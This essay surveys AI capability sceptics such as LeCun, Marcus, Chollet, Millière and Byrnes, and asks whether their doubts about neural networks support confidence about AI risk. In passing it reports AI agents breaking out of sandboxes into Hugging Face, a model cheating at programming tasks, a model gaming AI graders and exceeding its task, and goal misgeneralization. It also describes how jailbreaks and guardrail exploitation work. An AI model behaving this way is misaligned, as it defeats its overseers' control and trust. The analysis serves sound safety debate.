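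ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. People can solve every game, but the best AI model at the test's release scored under 1%.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it. The scores differ because of the harness, the software around the model that controls what it remembers between moves. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI-designed features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories.

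OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the higher score as saturating the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, had compared that score with the 7.8% an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got on the standard harness. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. But the higher score is the relevant one for judging what people can build with Astra, because any developer can use the same memory features.

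With the second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Astra's notes recorded each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented. In a separate setup that let it run code, it started one maze game by writing a program to find routes, then added others for fighting and for predicting patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what it saw. This looks a lot like the mixture of pattern recognition and program-building that Chollet had said general AI would need.

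ARC Prize called Astra a step change in capability but said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and Chollet reviewed the post before publication. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, denied that Astra had reached AGI. The games are small, their rules are fixed, and each has a definite way to win, none of which is true of running a company. A coverage objector can add that OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games. Even so, the general version of the objection predicts failure when a system has to discover both the rules and the goal for itself, and Astra mostly succeeded. The result is less of a problem for the split version, because winning a short game doesn't require holding on to a purpose for months.

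Chollet also shortened his AGI forecast during these years, from about ten years away to about five in 2025. In March 2026 he spoke of the early 2030s, which is nearly the same date, so the large change came in 2025, after o3 and well before Astra. Yet Chollet (2025) still maintained in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a talk at a machine-learning conference, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". He came to expect AGI sooner because he thought the field had begun to do something other than scale pretraining.

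### What would have given Millière pause

The philosopher Raphaël Millière borrowed Chollet's levels in a 2022 interview, when he was at Columbia University. His interviewer, who disagreed with him on most topics, reported that Millière found recent progress impressive but completely disregarded existential risk from AI. The interviewer attributed this to the limits of deep learning in understanding, combining concepts and generalizing. By that account, Millière held the interpolation objection in almost its pure form, although in his own published remarks he discusses capability and draws no explicit conclusion about risk.

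He doubted that the language models of the time had reached broad generalization. GPT-3 could do arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, but its training text contained plenty of arithmetic, so the problems were not really out-of-distribution. He also objected to treating scaling laws as a measure of intelligence. Those laws describe how prediction of the next piece of text improves as the model grows, and such prediction is at best a proxy for intelligence in a narrow sense.

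Unusually for a sceptic, he said it would give him pause if models basically similar to those of 2022 reached human level on some of the hardest tests just by being massive, with minimal changes to their architecture. He named ARC, all the tasks in a large collection called BIG-bench, and Winoground, which tests how models combine words and images.

The ARC part of this condition is about half met. o3 came close to human scores on the version of the test that existed when Millière spoke, and according to Chollet's book it passed the nominal human baseline. Size alone didn't produce this result, since models that had only been made larger were stuck near 10%. It is unclear whether reasoning at length counts as a change of architecture, because the network can stay much the same while its training and use change a good deal, and Millière's wording doesn't cover that case. He also asked for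 success on the whole set of tests, so success on ARC alone wouldn't meet his condition.

He said that success on these tests would perhaps give him "more faith in emergent features of transformer models at scale" (a transformer is the type of network behind language models). That would change his view of the models' capabilities. He might then have started to worry about existential risk, or he might have found another reason not to.

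One reader of the interview pressed this point, asking people who dismiss deep learning to say explicitly whether everyone was safe only because their field had failed to solve a problem it was openly trying to solve. He found it odd to answer a question about danger by saying that the industry wasn't approaching the danger fast enough. Another reader replied that Millière's position could still make sense if he expected general AI to come after his lifetime and gave near-term problems a lot of weight. That defence is coherent, but it is a claim about timing, and it gets weaker each time AI passes a test earlier than expected.

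### Views of risk when views of capability moved

If Chollet's view of AI risk depended mainly on the limits of neural networks, he should have become more worried when he shortened his forecast. His public comments on o3 and the ARC tests concern capability, and nothing in them suggests that he did. His position is still consistent, because his argument against an intelligence explosion relied on bottlenecks, which constrain machines equally, however intelligent they are. He could therefore halve his timeline without changing that argument.

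Because Chollet is consistent on this point, his work on generalization gives no support to people who cite it as a reason to be calm about AI in general. He thinks AGI is feasible, is trying to build it and expects it within about a decade. His description of networks as fitted curves is a claim about one technique, and he expects another to succeed. Anyone who uses that description to dismiss the risk would also need the argument about bottlenecks, and a separate reason to think that a general AI that improves slowly would have the right goals.

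Millière's case is less clear-cut. In a 2025 paper on what he calls shallow alignment, he argued that current methods of making language models safe are inadequate. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but attackers get around this training by setting these norms against each other, for example by presenting a harmful request as a way to be helpful. People facing such a conflict can think through which norm should take priority. Millière argued that language models have only shallow habits of good behaviour and can't do this reliably, and that training them to reason at length hasn't solved the problem.

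The paper is mainly about misuse by people, so it doesn't show that he has come to fear a takeover. It still makes a claim about alignment, which he reached by starting from a limit. In 2022, according to his interviewer, poor generalization was a reason to set existential risk aside. In 2025 he described poor generalization in the safety training itself, in systems whose other skills had by then improved a great deal. Someone who thinks networks behave sensibly only near their training data should expect this, because developers teach good behaviour by example too, and an attacker can look for requests that the examples didn't cover.

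## Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus: similar limits, opposite views of risk

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus both think that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He spent years as chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who built an AI company and sold it to Uber.

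LeCun and Marcus disagree about the danger. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with rogue AI agents. Marcus signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

### What LeCun thinks language models lack

LeCun explains his doubts at length in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and it can give every word a probability because its vocabulary is limited. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video, since each frame contains countless details that the earlier frames don't determine. LeCun thinks a system should learn an abstract description that leaves those details out, and make its predictions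 in terms of that description. The ideal gas law, for example, relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume while ignoring where each molecule is.

He also wants a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action. A system with a world model can plan in a situation it has never faced by predicting the results of different actions. He says a pure language model has no such procedure, so its developers must train it for every situation it may encounter. They can't, because there is always a long tail of questions outside the training set. When a user asks one of those, a model that had seemed brilliant may fail to understand something basic.

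This is close to the interpolation objection, but LeCun makes exceptions. He no longer counts a system as a pure language model if it generates many candidate answers and uses a second network to choose among them, which he regards as a primitive kind of search. According to a Korean news report, Park (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he also said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that, except in mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated.

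So LeCun's claim, like Chollet's claim about frozen networks, now covers fewer systems than it first seems to. The exception for software also makes it harder to infer safety from the limit, because an AI system would need skill with software to break into other computers.

### The 2021 result on extrapolation

LeCun can't mean that networks interpolate in the geometric sense, because he, Balestriero and a colleague argued that they don't in the 2021 paper on convex hulls. They also showed that new examples can fall outside the hull even when the data has a simple underlying structure. On a circle, for example, the angle alone fixes each point, yet a new point always lies outside the polygon that joins the old ones. With 100 evenly spaced points, it lies outside by at most 0.05% of the radius. That is extrapolation by the paper's definition, even though the new point is close to a known one.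 The dimension that matters for the hull is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data, which is two for the circle and can be very large for photographs.

This result is compatible with LeCun's complaint about the long tail, which concerns questions with nothing sufficiently similar in the training data.

### Why LeCun expects later machines to obey

LeCun told Manyika there was "no question in my mind" that machines will eventually match human intelligence in every domain, though he thinks this will take several conceptual breakthroughs. He compares the scientists of that future to PhD advisors whose students may be cleverer than they are. He says that people will still tell the machines what to work on and that "we will still be their boss."

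LeCun's low estimate of the risk must therefore rest on the view that transformative AI is unlikely to have harmful goals, not that it is unlikely to arrive. That view is a claim about alignment. The limits of language models can't support it, because LeCun expects a different design to overcome them.

LeCun gave several other reasons while he was still at Meta, in an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*. One was that engineers will make AI safe gradually, through testing and refinement, as they did with jet airliners. TIME's editors noted that thousands of passengers died in that process. Trial and error works if people can notice the errors and still correct them, so the comparison assumes that no early failure of AI will be irreversible. LeCun's answer is that progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, and he repeated in Seoul that an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear.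 This is a claim about the pace of progress, like Chollet's argument about bottlenecks.

LeCun also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He thinks that desire belongs to social species with hierarchies, and pointed out that orangutans are clever without having it. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence automatically produces a desire for power. But Ngo and colleagues' worry doesn't require a machine to want power for its own sake. Resources are useful for achieving almost any goal, so a machine with a demanding objective could have many uses for a data centre.

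LeCun's most specific proposal is to build in objectives and guardrails so that the system "by construction, cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". He thinks designing the guardrails won't be as hard as people claim, because it is somewhat like designing laws for people.

A simplified version of the proposal looks like this. The world model $f$ predicts each state $\hat s_t$ from the previous state and an action $a_t$. The system then looks for actions that

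$$\text{minimize}\;\sum_t C(\hat s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\hat s_t)\le 0,\qquad\text{where}\quad \hat s_t=f(\hat s_{t-1},a_t).$$

Here $C$ measures how far a state is from the objective, and the guardrail $g$ is positive when the state breaks a rule.

If the search works, the system will never choose a plan that it predicts will break the rule as $g$ measures it. The plan can still do harm if $f$ makes a wrong prediction, or if $g$ rates a harmful state as acceptable. The second error is unlikely with a rule such as "keep the arm below a certain speed". But "don't hurt anyone" requires something that recognizes harm, most likely a network that learned to do so from examples. The part of the machine meant to keep it safe would then have the same problem that LeCun finds in language models.

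### Byrnes's critique and a reply to it

Steven Byrnes (2023) examined a more detailed version of the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. This version includes a world model, an actor that proposes plans, and an "intrinsic cost" module that plays roughly the role of innate human drives, such as the drive to avoid pain. A critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests that a machine built this way would be controllable and even empathetic. Byrnes thinks that is possible, but only if someone first solves a hard technical problem about what goes into the intrinsic cost.

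People could label situations as good or bad for the humans in them, train a network on the labels, and include the network's score in the intrinsic cost. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, quotes two problems he sees with this. The first is that the score may not generalize well to situations the labels didn't cover. Suppose the score goes up when the machine watches films of happy people. The machine might start making its own films, and find that manipulating the textures in a certain way raises the score far more than any real happiness would.

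The second problem is with the critic. A machine that can invent new technology could change the world in unprecedented ways. If the critic mistakenly rates one of those outcomes as excellent, the machine is likely to find it, because it plans by searching for highly rated outcomes.

Even rare guardrail errors matter when a planner searches through many plans. Suppose, for illustration, that a guardrail wrongly approves only one harmful plan in a million, which would look excellent in testing. A planner that considers ten million harmful plans will find about ten that the guardrail approves. If one of them scores better on the objective than every safe plan, perhaps because it skips an expensive precaution, the planner will choose it. The planner would then be exploiting gaps in the machine's training much as a human opponent would.

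The reply proposes an "Altruism Controller", a module that monitors how much concern for people, and how much things like power and resources, drive each kind of plan. Fetching a knife from a kitchen cabinet would normally be a practical matter, but a plan for a whole day should mostly reflect concern for people. If resources drove the day's plan more than usual, or the situation were completely new, the controller would make the system stop and reconsider.

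The reply concedes that this module could fail too, or that the robot could tamper with it, but points out that other mainstream approaches offer no guarantee either. That is a reasonable defence of working on the design, but it doesn't support LeCun's stronger claim that the machine would be safe by construction.

The reply suggests dealing with misleading scores by adding critics trained in subjects such as ethics, epistemology and psychology, so that the machine judges happiness by human standards of reasoning. Byrnes answered that he wouldn't know what code to write for this, even if only one person's opinions mattered. According to the reply itself, the design will likely depend on an enormous amount of new science, which people probably couldn't produce without help from an earlier AI system that was already safe.

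Stopping when a situation looks unfamiliar seems the most promising of these ideas. Waymo's cars do something similar, and LeCun told Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. But he wants this ability to drive curiosity. When a system can't reliably predict what an action will lead to, he says, it should take the action and learn from the result, as babies do when they throw toys from a high chair. A safe system would often need to avoid such actions. The guardrails could rule out dangerous experiments only if the system predicted the danger beforehand, and its predictions are least reliable in these cases.

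Objective-driven machines might still turn out to be safe. Because their world model and objective are separate, engineers know where to look when something goes wrong, which is an advantage over a single large network. But the hard part is unsolved, so the design doesn't justify having no concerns.

### How much of LeCun's confidence depends on the limits

In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. That claim depends on the limits of today's systems and doesn't cover later ones. His confidence about later systems comes from the guardrails, gradual progress and his view that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate.

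When TIME asked LeCun why he disagreed with Hinton, he gave one reason about capability and one about alignment. The first was that Hinton thinks language models are smarter than LeCun does. The second was that Hinton is wrong to infer that a more intelligent entity will want to take over. If new results persuaded LeCun that language models were on the way to human-level AI, he would lose only the first reason. His view of risk therefore doesn't seem to depend on capability limits, and he can consistently expect superhuman machines without fearing them.

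LeCun is less consistent about the systems that already exist. The guardrails he proposes are for a kind of machine he hopes to build, so they won't help if language models equipped with search and tools become dangerous first. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. But in the conversation with Manyika he said that fine-tuning covers the common questions and always leaves out many rarer ones.

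The two statements are compatible only if the answers in the tail are too confused to hurt anyone, and the attacks on safety training that Millière discusses are evidence against that. LeCun applies the limit to how intelligent language models can become, but seems to forget it when considering whether safety training will hold.

His explanation of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, doesn't rely on the agents being incapable either. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the break-in. But following instructions literally, in a way nobody wanted, is a standard example of specification gaming, so his explanation doesn't show that the incident was unrelated to alignment.

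According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun worries more that large technology companies will influence regulation to protect themselves from new competitors. That worry is compatible with any view of the limits of neural networks.

### Marcus on rules and examples

Marcus's central complaint is that networks learn from examples without learning the rule behind them. Since the 1990s he has illustrated this with a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers, so that 0110 goes in and 0110 comes out. If all the training numbers are even, their last digit is always 0, and the trained network will typically output 0110 when given 0111.

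The way training works explains the mistake. In the standard method, each example changes a connection's weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\delta\,x,$$

where $x$ is the signal arriving through the connection, $\delta$ measures the error at the other end, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The last input digit is always 0 during training, so $x$ is 0 and the weights on its connections never change. The last output digit should also always be 0, and the network learns to produce that regardless of the input. A person would probably guess that the rule is "copy the number", though the examples fit "copy the first three digits and write 0" equally well.

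*Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2026) makes a similar argument about modern systems, with the Tower of Hanoi as an example. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that language models could solve it with a few disks but failed completely with more, even though one short procedure works for any number.

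Rare slips could cause part of that collapse, even if the model understands the rule. A puzzle with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. If a model got each move right 99.9% of the time, it would solve the seven-disk puzzle in about 88% of attempts and the ten-disk puzzle in about 36%.

Marcus also cites a Tufts University experiment that tested two robot-control models built on language models. The better one completed a three-block task in 34% of attempts, and neither could complete the four-block version. A hybrid system, which used a neural network to recognize the blocks and a conventional symbolic program to plan the moves, succeeded in 95% of attempts with three blocks. It succeeded in 78% with four, although it hadn't seen that version before.

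Rare slips can't explain why the hybrid did so much better with three blocks, but they might explain much of the decline from three blocks to four. A 34% success rate over seven moves works out to about 86% per move, which would give only about 10% over the fifteen moves that four blocks require.

Scott Alexander pointed out in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* that later models quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Marcus wrote in *GPT 5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* that people were posting the usual ridiculous errors within hours.

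Alexander is right that a list of current errors is a poor predictor of what the next model will get wrong, but users did keep finding new errors, as Marcus says. How often errors occur in real use and how much harm they cause matter more for judging risk.

### Harm from systems that people trust too much

Marcus thinks these errors are a reason to worry about AI. In March 2023 he signed a letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. His main concern was mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used, and he still didn't believe that superintelligence was near. The same year he sat beside OpenAI's Sam Altman at a Senate hearing where, according to AFP, both men urged politicians to consider regulation.

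Marcus wrote in 2025 that people were kidding themselves if they thought language models led directly to the sort of AGI that could "fundamentally transform society for the good". That wording leaves open whether they could transform it for the worse.

One of his reasons is that people overestimate these systems. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that in a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he called language models "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the Eliza effect, the tendency to treat a program as if it had human abilities.

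Because of this tendency, a more accurate system can do more harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system gives a wrong answer 5% of the time and people catch 95% of the errors. Then 0.25% of its answers are uncaught errors. An improved version is wrong only 1% of the time, but people check it less carefully and catch only half the errors, so the rate of uncaught errors rises to 0.5%. If they also use it ten times as much, the number of uncaught errors rises twentyfold. With enough further improvement, the harm would shrink again. This danger is greatest when a system is good enough that people stop checking it but not good enough to be left unchecked.

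A writer who generally dismisses stories of AI takeover imagines an architecture firm that replaces 99% of its architects with a chatbot. A developer describes the apartment block he wants, gets an attractive 3D model, and sends it to the builders. The design has no boiler room, the basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, and the ventilation is wrong for the climate, so the flats fill with mould. The tenants suffer, but the developer still makes a bigger profit than he would have with human architects because the design was so cheap.

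The same happens in other professions, and a shrinking number of experts spend their time fixing the mistakes. Eventually the US military rebuilds its nuclear warning system with AI tools. An AI code checker finds no errors, and the system performs well in over a million hours of simulations. The system then mistakes a group of escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

The warning system in this story fails just as the interpolation objection predicts, and it causes a catastrophe because people had given it a job in which a single failure could kill millions. No machine in the story competently pursues a goal in a novel situation. Anyone who argues that networks are harmless because they fail when something unexpected happens also has to assume that people won't give them such dangerous jobs.

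The writer thinks the full scenario is very unlikely, and some steps are much weaker than others. People usually stop using a product that gives visibly bad results. In the United States, the National Eating Disorders Association announced that a chatbot would replace its staff, but withdrew the chatbot soon after it started giving weight-loss advice. The story avoids this problem by having one person buy the product and others live with the consequences, which is believable for cheap flats. It is much less believable for nuclear weapons, because commanders who accepted a bad warning system would be in danger too.

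LeCun, by contrast, points to automatic emergency braking, which relies on neural networks. He told Manyika that it has reduced frontal collisions in Europe by 40%. Those networks have limits too, but they do one narrow job while a human driver does the rest. LeCun and Marcus can therefore agree about how networks fail and still disagree about the danger, because LeCun trusts companies and governments to use limited systems sensibly and Marcus doesn't.

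### Marcus after GPT-6 Astra

Marcus had to reconsider some of this on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than any earlier model. That day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the system impressive and the news "extraordinarily vindicating". He had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI with symbolic world models, which explicitly describe how an environment works, and Astra had built such models as it played.

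How far this vindicates Marcus depends on where the symbols came from. He has long recommended hybrids, in which engineers combine a neural network with classical software for reasoning and planning. If Astra's network learned in training to write its own symbolic notes, he was right that symbols are useful, but engineers didn't need to add them. If OpenAI built in special machinery for the purpose, his case is stronger. He complains in the post that outsiders know little about how Astra works.

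Marcus called the robustness of the new ability "THE key question". He suspected that Astra would do best in fields where answers are easy to verify and would have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. At the end of 2024 he had made a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks for AI, and as far as he knew, no system had yet succeeded at any of them.

Marcus is more uncertain about risk in the post. Because he didn't know what was going on inside Astra, he was less confident about what it could do and about "what new risks we may encounter", and he doubted that the world was ready. Astra seemed to him harder to monitor than earlier systems, which he thought was a bad combination with greater capability. But it also seemed easier to align, and he wasn't sure why. Nine months earlier he had said of language models that "you can't really align them", according to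 Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He described the whole post as very tentative.

A later version of Astra provides some evidence about robustness. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. He also wrote that it tends to go beyond its task and seems very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's summary of early reactions, so it doesn't establish how common the failures are.

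If he is right, Marcus was correct to expect unreliability. But a system that solves very hard problems and misses the point of the request fails differently from a network that can't copy odd numbers. Its skill has generalized better than its grasp of what people want, which is closer to what people who worry about alignment expect.

Some of Marcus's conclusions depend on the limits of neural networks. If networks became reliable, people would be right to trust them, and his fear of mediocre AI would no longer be justified. His claim that nobody can really align language models also seems to depend on those limits, since a network that follows rules only near its training examples can't be relied on to follow a rule against doing harm. His case for regulation, monitoring and openness about how systems work doesn't depend on those limits, because all three matter at least as much for a highly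 capable system.

Marcus's reaction to Astra fits this division. Someone who objected mainly because of capability limits should have become more worried when a network built and used models of unfamiliar games, and Marcus did become less sure that he knew what the risks were. He can consistently worry about both weak and strong AI, because incompetent and competent systems can do different kinds of harm. Better test scores alone therefore can't reassure him. Judging by what he found missing in Astra, he would also want to know that its abilities were robust and that outsiders could see how it worked.

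## Steven Byrnes, Sarah Constantin and surveyed researchers: doubt about capability alongside concern about risk

Steven Byrnes, who criticized LeCun's guardrails, shares LeCun's doubts about large language models and works full-time on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he calls himself an "LLM plateau-ist", someone who expects language models to stop improving before they can transform the world. He also thinks it obvious that some other kind of AI will transform it eventually. He reasons that computers will one day be able to run algorithms like the human brain's, as insightful as any person but 100 times faster, and that there could be trillions of copies.

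Byrnes is annoyed by people who dismiss all worry about AI because language models are limited. He says those limits can make someone confident that transformative AI isn't imminent, but he doesn't see why they should make anyone much more confident that it will go well. This is a short reply to the interpolation objection from someone who accepts its conclusion about language models.

Byrnes goes a little further than the reply requires, writing that he would be slightly *less* worried if language models were enough for transformative AI. When a reader asked about this, he explained that he expects transformative AI to depend on reinforcement learning much more centrally than language models did, and that more reinforcement learning generally makes a system less safe. His view resembles the invented case in which the other routes to transformative AI are more dangerous than the one that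 stalls.

Developers have since reduced that contrast by training language models with reinforcement learning on real tasks, as Anthropic did with the model that learned to cheat at programming. If Byrnes is right about reinforcement learning, this training makes language models less safe than the ones in his comparison.

He deliberately gives no argument that language models are limited. He has ideas about what powerful AI requires, but if they are right, publishing them might help someone build it sooner. Readers therefore can't check his forecast, only the post's argument about what would follow if the forecast were true.

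### Chess engines

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note saying that he basically stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that chess engines show no sign of a plateau. Stockfish 18, from 2026, crushes the 2024 version, which crushes the 2023 version, and none of them is going to take over the world. He said he should have written that language models might keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others, and that the others are important enough to stop the models from becoming transformative. He pointed out that a chess engine does plateau at 50% on a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

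The new wording protects Byrnes's view from the bad objection that rising scores refute it, since his claim is about abilities that the tests don't measure. But it also makes the view harder to test. When GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 three months later, a plateau-ist could say that those games weren't among the important things. Hardly any result would count against a plateau-ist who doesn't name the important things in advance, and Byrnes has reasons for not naming them.

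The comparison with chess engines also makes language models look safer than it should. A chess engine is harmless because it deals with nothing beyond the board, but a language model that will always lack something important might still be good at writing code or persuading people, and those skills are useful for doing harm. Byrnes acknowledged in a 2023 comment that he had recently become less certain about this. He wrote that language models might not be the most powerful kind of AI but might still be powerful enough to launch a successful coup. He didn't think a coup would happen, but he wasn't confident enough to argue against preparing for one.

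### Constantin and the date of the danger

Byrnes gives two examples of people who fail to distinguish "AI may kill everyone" from the claim that a language model will do it. One is Sarah Constantin, in her essay *Why I am not an AI doomer*. By his account, she agrees that artificial general intelligence is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making an AI value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She disputes only that scaling language models will bring this about soon. Byrnes thinks she should have picked a different title.

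Passages from the essay that readers quoted on the forum LessWrong fit this description. Constantin's reason for doubt is very close to the interpolation objection, because she holds that nobody knows how to build machines that "can pursue goals coherently and persistently". She argues that an agent has to reason about what its actions will cause, not just about which things tend to occur together. It also has to keep its goal when its way of describing the world changes. Her example is a chess engine trained on one format for representing the game, which generally couldn't transfer its knowledge to another.

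Readers disputed both points. One replied that anybody can connect a chess engine to a network that reads pictures of boards, and another answered that a person would then have supplied the translation. A third thought that video games would be an easy way to teach machines about cause and effect, because a player finds out what happens when it acts. Astra's success in games without instructions is some evidence for that prediction. It is weaker evidence on whether a system would keep a goal while its whole picture of the world changed.

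Constantin makes a claim about capability limits, but she also accepts a pessimistic claim about alignment. One reader wrote that they would probably still call themselves a doomer if they held her views. The person who posted the essay summarized her forecast as more than ten years until AI with real agency, and ten years is long only compared with forecasts that expect it almost immediately.

Her closing paragraphs, which Byrnes's summary leaves out, make her title easier to defend. She argues that the dangerous kind of advance would have to come from rare "maverick dreamer types", because ordinary researchers are rewarded for steady progress on existing networks. There might be few enough of these mavericks to talk to individually, and persuading them not to promote their ideas could be "remarkably tractable". This second reason for calm is that such a machine is less likely to exist,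 whatever its behavior would be.

It also looks like the weaker of her two reasons. A reader predicted that investment in AI would grow enormously and that leading researchers would turn to whatever was missing. Chollet and LeCun, who both doubt that language models are enough, are already working on this.

### Rao and the missing body

The other example is Venkatesh Rao's essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. According to Byrnes, Rao concludes that a language model trained on internet data won't be a powerful agent but that an AI trained in a robot body could be. Byrnes says Rao stops there, as if the need for a robot body showed that talk of existential risk is stupid. He objects that people will obviously build such robots sooner or later, so the discussion of risk should start from Rao's conclusion.

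Rao is more interested in whether special fears about networks mean anything than in what networks can do. He accepts ordinary fears, such as killer drones or a bad software update that disables a fleet of cars. But he thinks words like "intelligence" and "intention" have a clear sense only for a being that, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be. Without that, he says, people take one measurable ability, such as planning further ahead, and imagine a whole mind growing along with it, though by that measure a printed bus schedule could be said to think 1,000 moves ahead.

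Rao thinks there can be something it is like to be a machine only if the machine has a coherent experience of a world. A growing child gets this from the actual world. Text and pictures scraped from the internet aren't about anything in the way a child's visual field is, so a network trained on them can at best have something like a dream.

Near the end, Rao considers instead feeding an AI large amounts of structured sensory data, for example through a robot body, and calls this "much more promising". He says it might eventually lead to an alignment problem that differs from ordinary engineering, but he considers that about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

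Byrnes is therefore right that Rao's argument has a gap, but slightly wrong about how Rao fills it. Rao allows that supplying the missing ingredient could matter, so he isn't claiming that its absence proves safety. He then gives a tiny probability without arguing for it. A reader noticed this and asked in the comments whether Rao thought that nobody would ever make such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to.

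Rao's reply combined parts of the second and third answers. He wrote that any AI with a full experience of the world would also have properties that made alignment a matter of normal risk management, comparable at best to dealing with sharks or a virus. He added that 100 times more computation doesn't make an agent 100 times more effective, because reality is hard to deal with however fast one thinks, and that people may already be near the limit.

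Neither answer depends on language models or interpolation. The answer about effectiveness resembles Chollet's argument about bottlenecks and, like it, is partly right. The answer about alignment is asserted without argument. Rao's requirement of experience also seems unnecessary for goal misgeneralization, since the agent that hoarded useless keys pursued the wrong goal whether or not it subjectively experienced anything.

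### What follows if the dispute is about timing

Constantin's position makes the disagreement about when AI will become dangerous rather than whether it will, and people then have to base what they do now on that timing. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that plateau-ists could feel pretty good about 2023 and probably 2024, but should be increasingly uncertain after that. He argued that AI research had changed beyond recognition in 10 or 20 years, so another 10 or 20 would be enough to invent, refine and scale up techniques that didn't yet exist.

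Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answers less patiently in his book *Human Compatible*. He compares researchers who rely on failing to reach human-level AI to a bus driver who heads for a cliff as fast as he can and assures his passengers that the bus will run out of fuel first. The comparison works well against anyone who accepts the danger and helps to build the technology anyway, but it has little force against LeCun, who expects human-level AI to arrive and denies the danger.

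The bus analogy also doesn't show that the cliff should be the passengers' first concern. If the bus will need to refuel several times on the way and someone on board is having a heart attack, they should deal with the heart attack first. Similarly, a person who thinks transformative AI is far off can rationally put present harms first, because those harms are certain and people know more about how to reduce them. Work done now on a distant AI system may also turn out to address the wrong design. Byrnes gives this argument some support, because he doubts that much of the current discussion of aligning language models would stay central if a different design took over.

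How far this goes depends on how long the preparation takes. If transformative AI has a constant chance of arriving each year and a median arrival time of $m$ years, the chance that it arrives within the $L$ years needed to prepare is

$$1-2^{-L/m}.$$

With 15 years of preparation and a median of 30 years, the chance is about 29%. With a median of 100 years, it is still about 10%. Assuming a constant yearly chance probably overstates the early years if several breakthroughs have to happen in sequence, so a plateau-ist could reasonably give lower figures. But they would have to be much lower to justify doing nothing rather than less.

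Someone who ranks AI risk below other risks still accepts that it is a risk. A person asked for time or money can reasonably reply that the risk is too far off to be a priority, but Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars goes further and suggests that the worry itself is foolish.

Byrnes finds a similar mismatch among people who do worry. When asked, many of them say there is at least a 50% chance that transformative AI won't be a language model, but they talk and act as if it certainly will be. He offers a charitable explanation, that the language-model scenario is more urgent and easier to work on, and an uncharitable one, that they don't believe the probabilities they give.

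### When a pause would backfire

The disagreement about routes also affects which policies make sense. When Byrnes wrote his post, the Future of Life Institute was campaigning for a pause on giant AI experiments with the letter that Marcus signed. Byrnes thought a pause would probably be good if transformative AI was going to be a language model, maybe good if it was going to fall in a broad middle category of designs, and probably harmful if it was going to be something else.

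His reason is that, under the last assumption, AI needs a better algorithm, not a bigger model. He estimates that a human brain performs fewer operations per second than one good graphics processor, and he thinks that with the right algorithm, a system on the scale of GPT-4, or far smaller, would be plenty for transformative AI. He also guesses that more work on scaling currently means less work on algorithms, and vice versa. If so, a rule against larger models would push people towards the research he considers dangerous.

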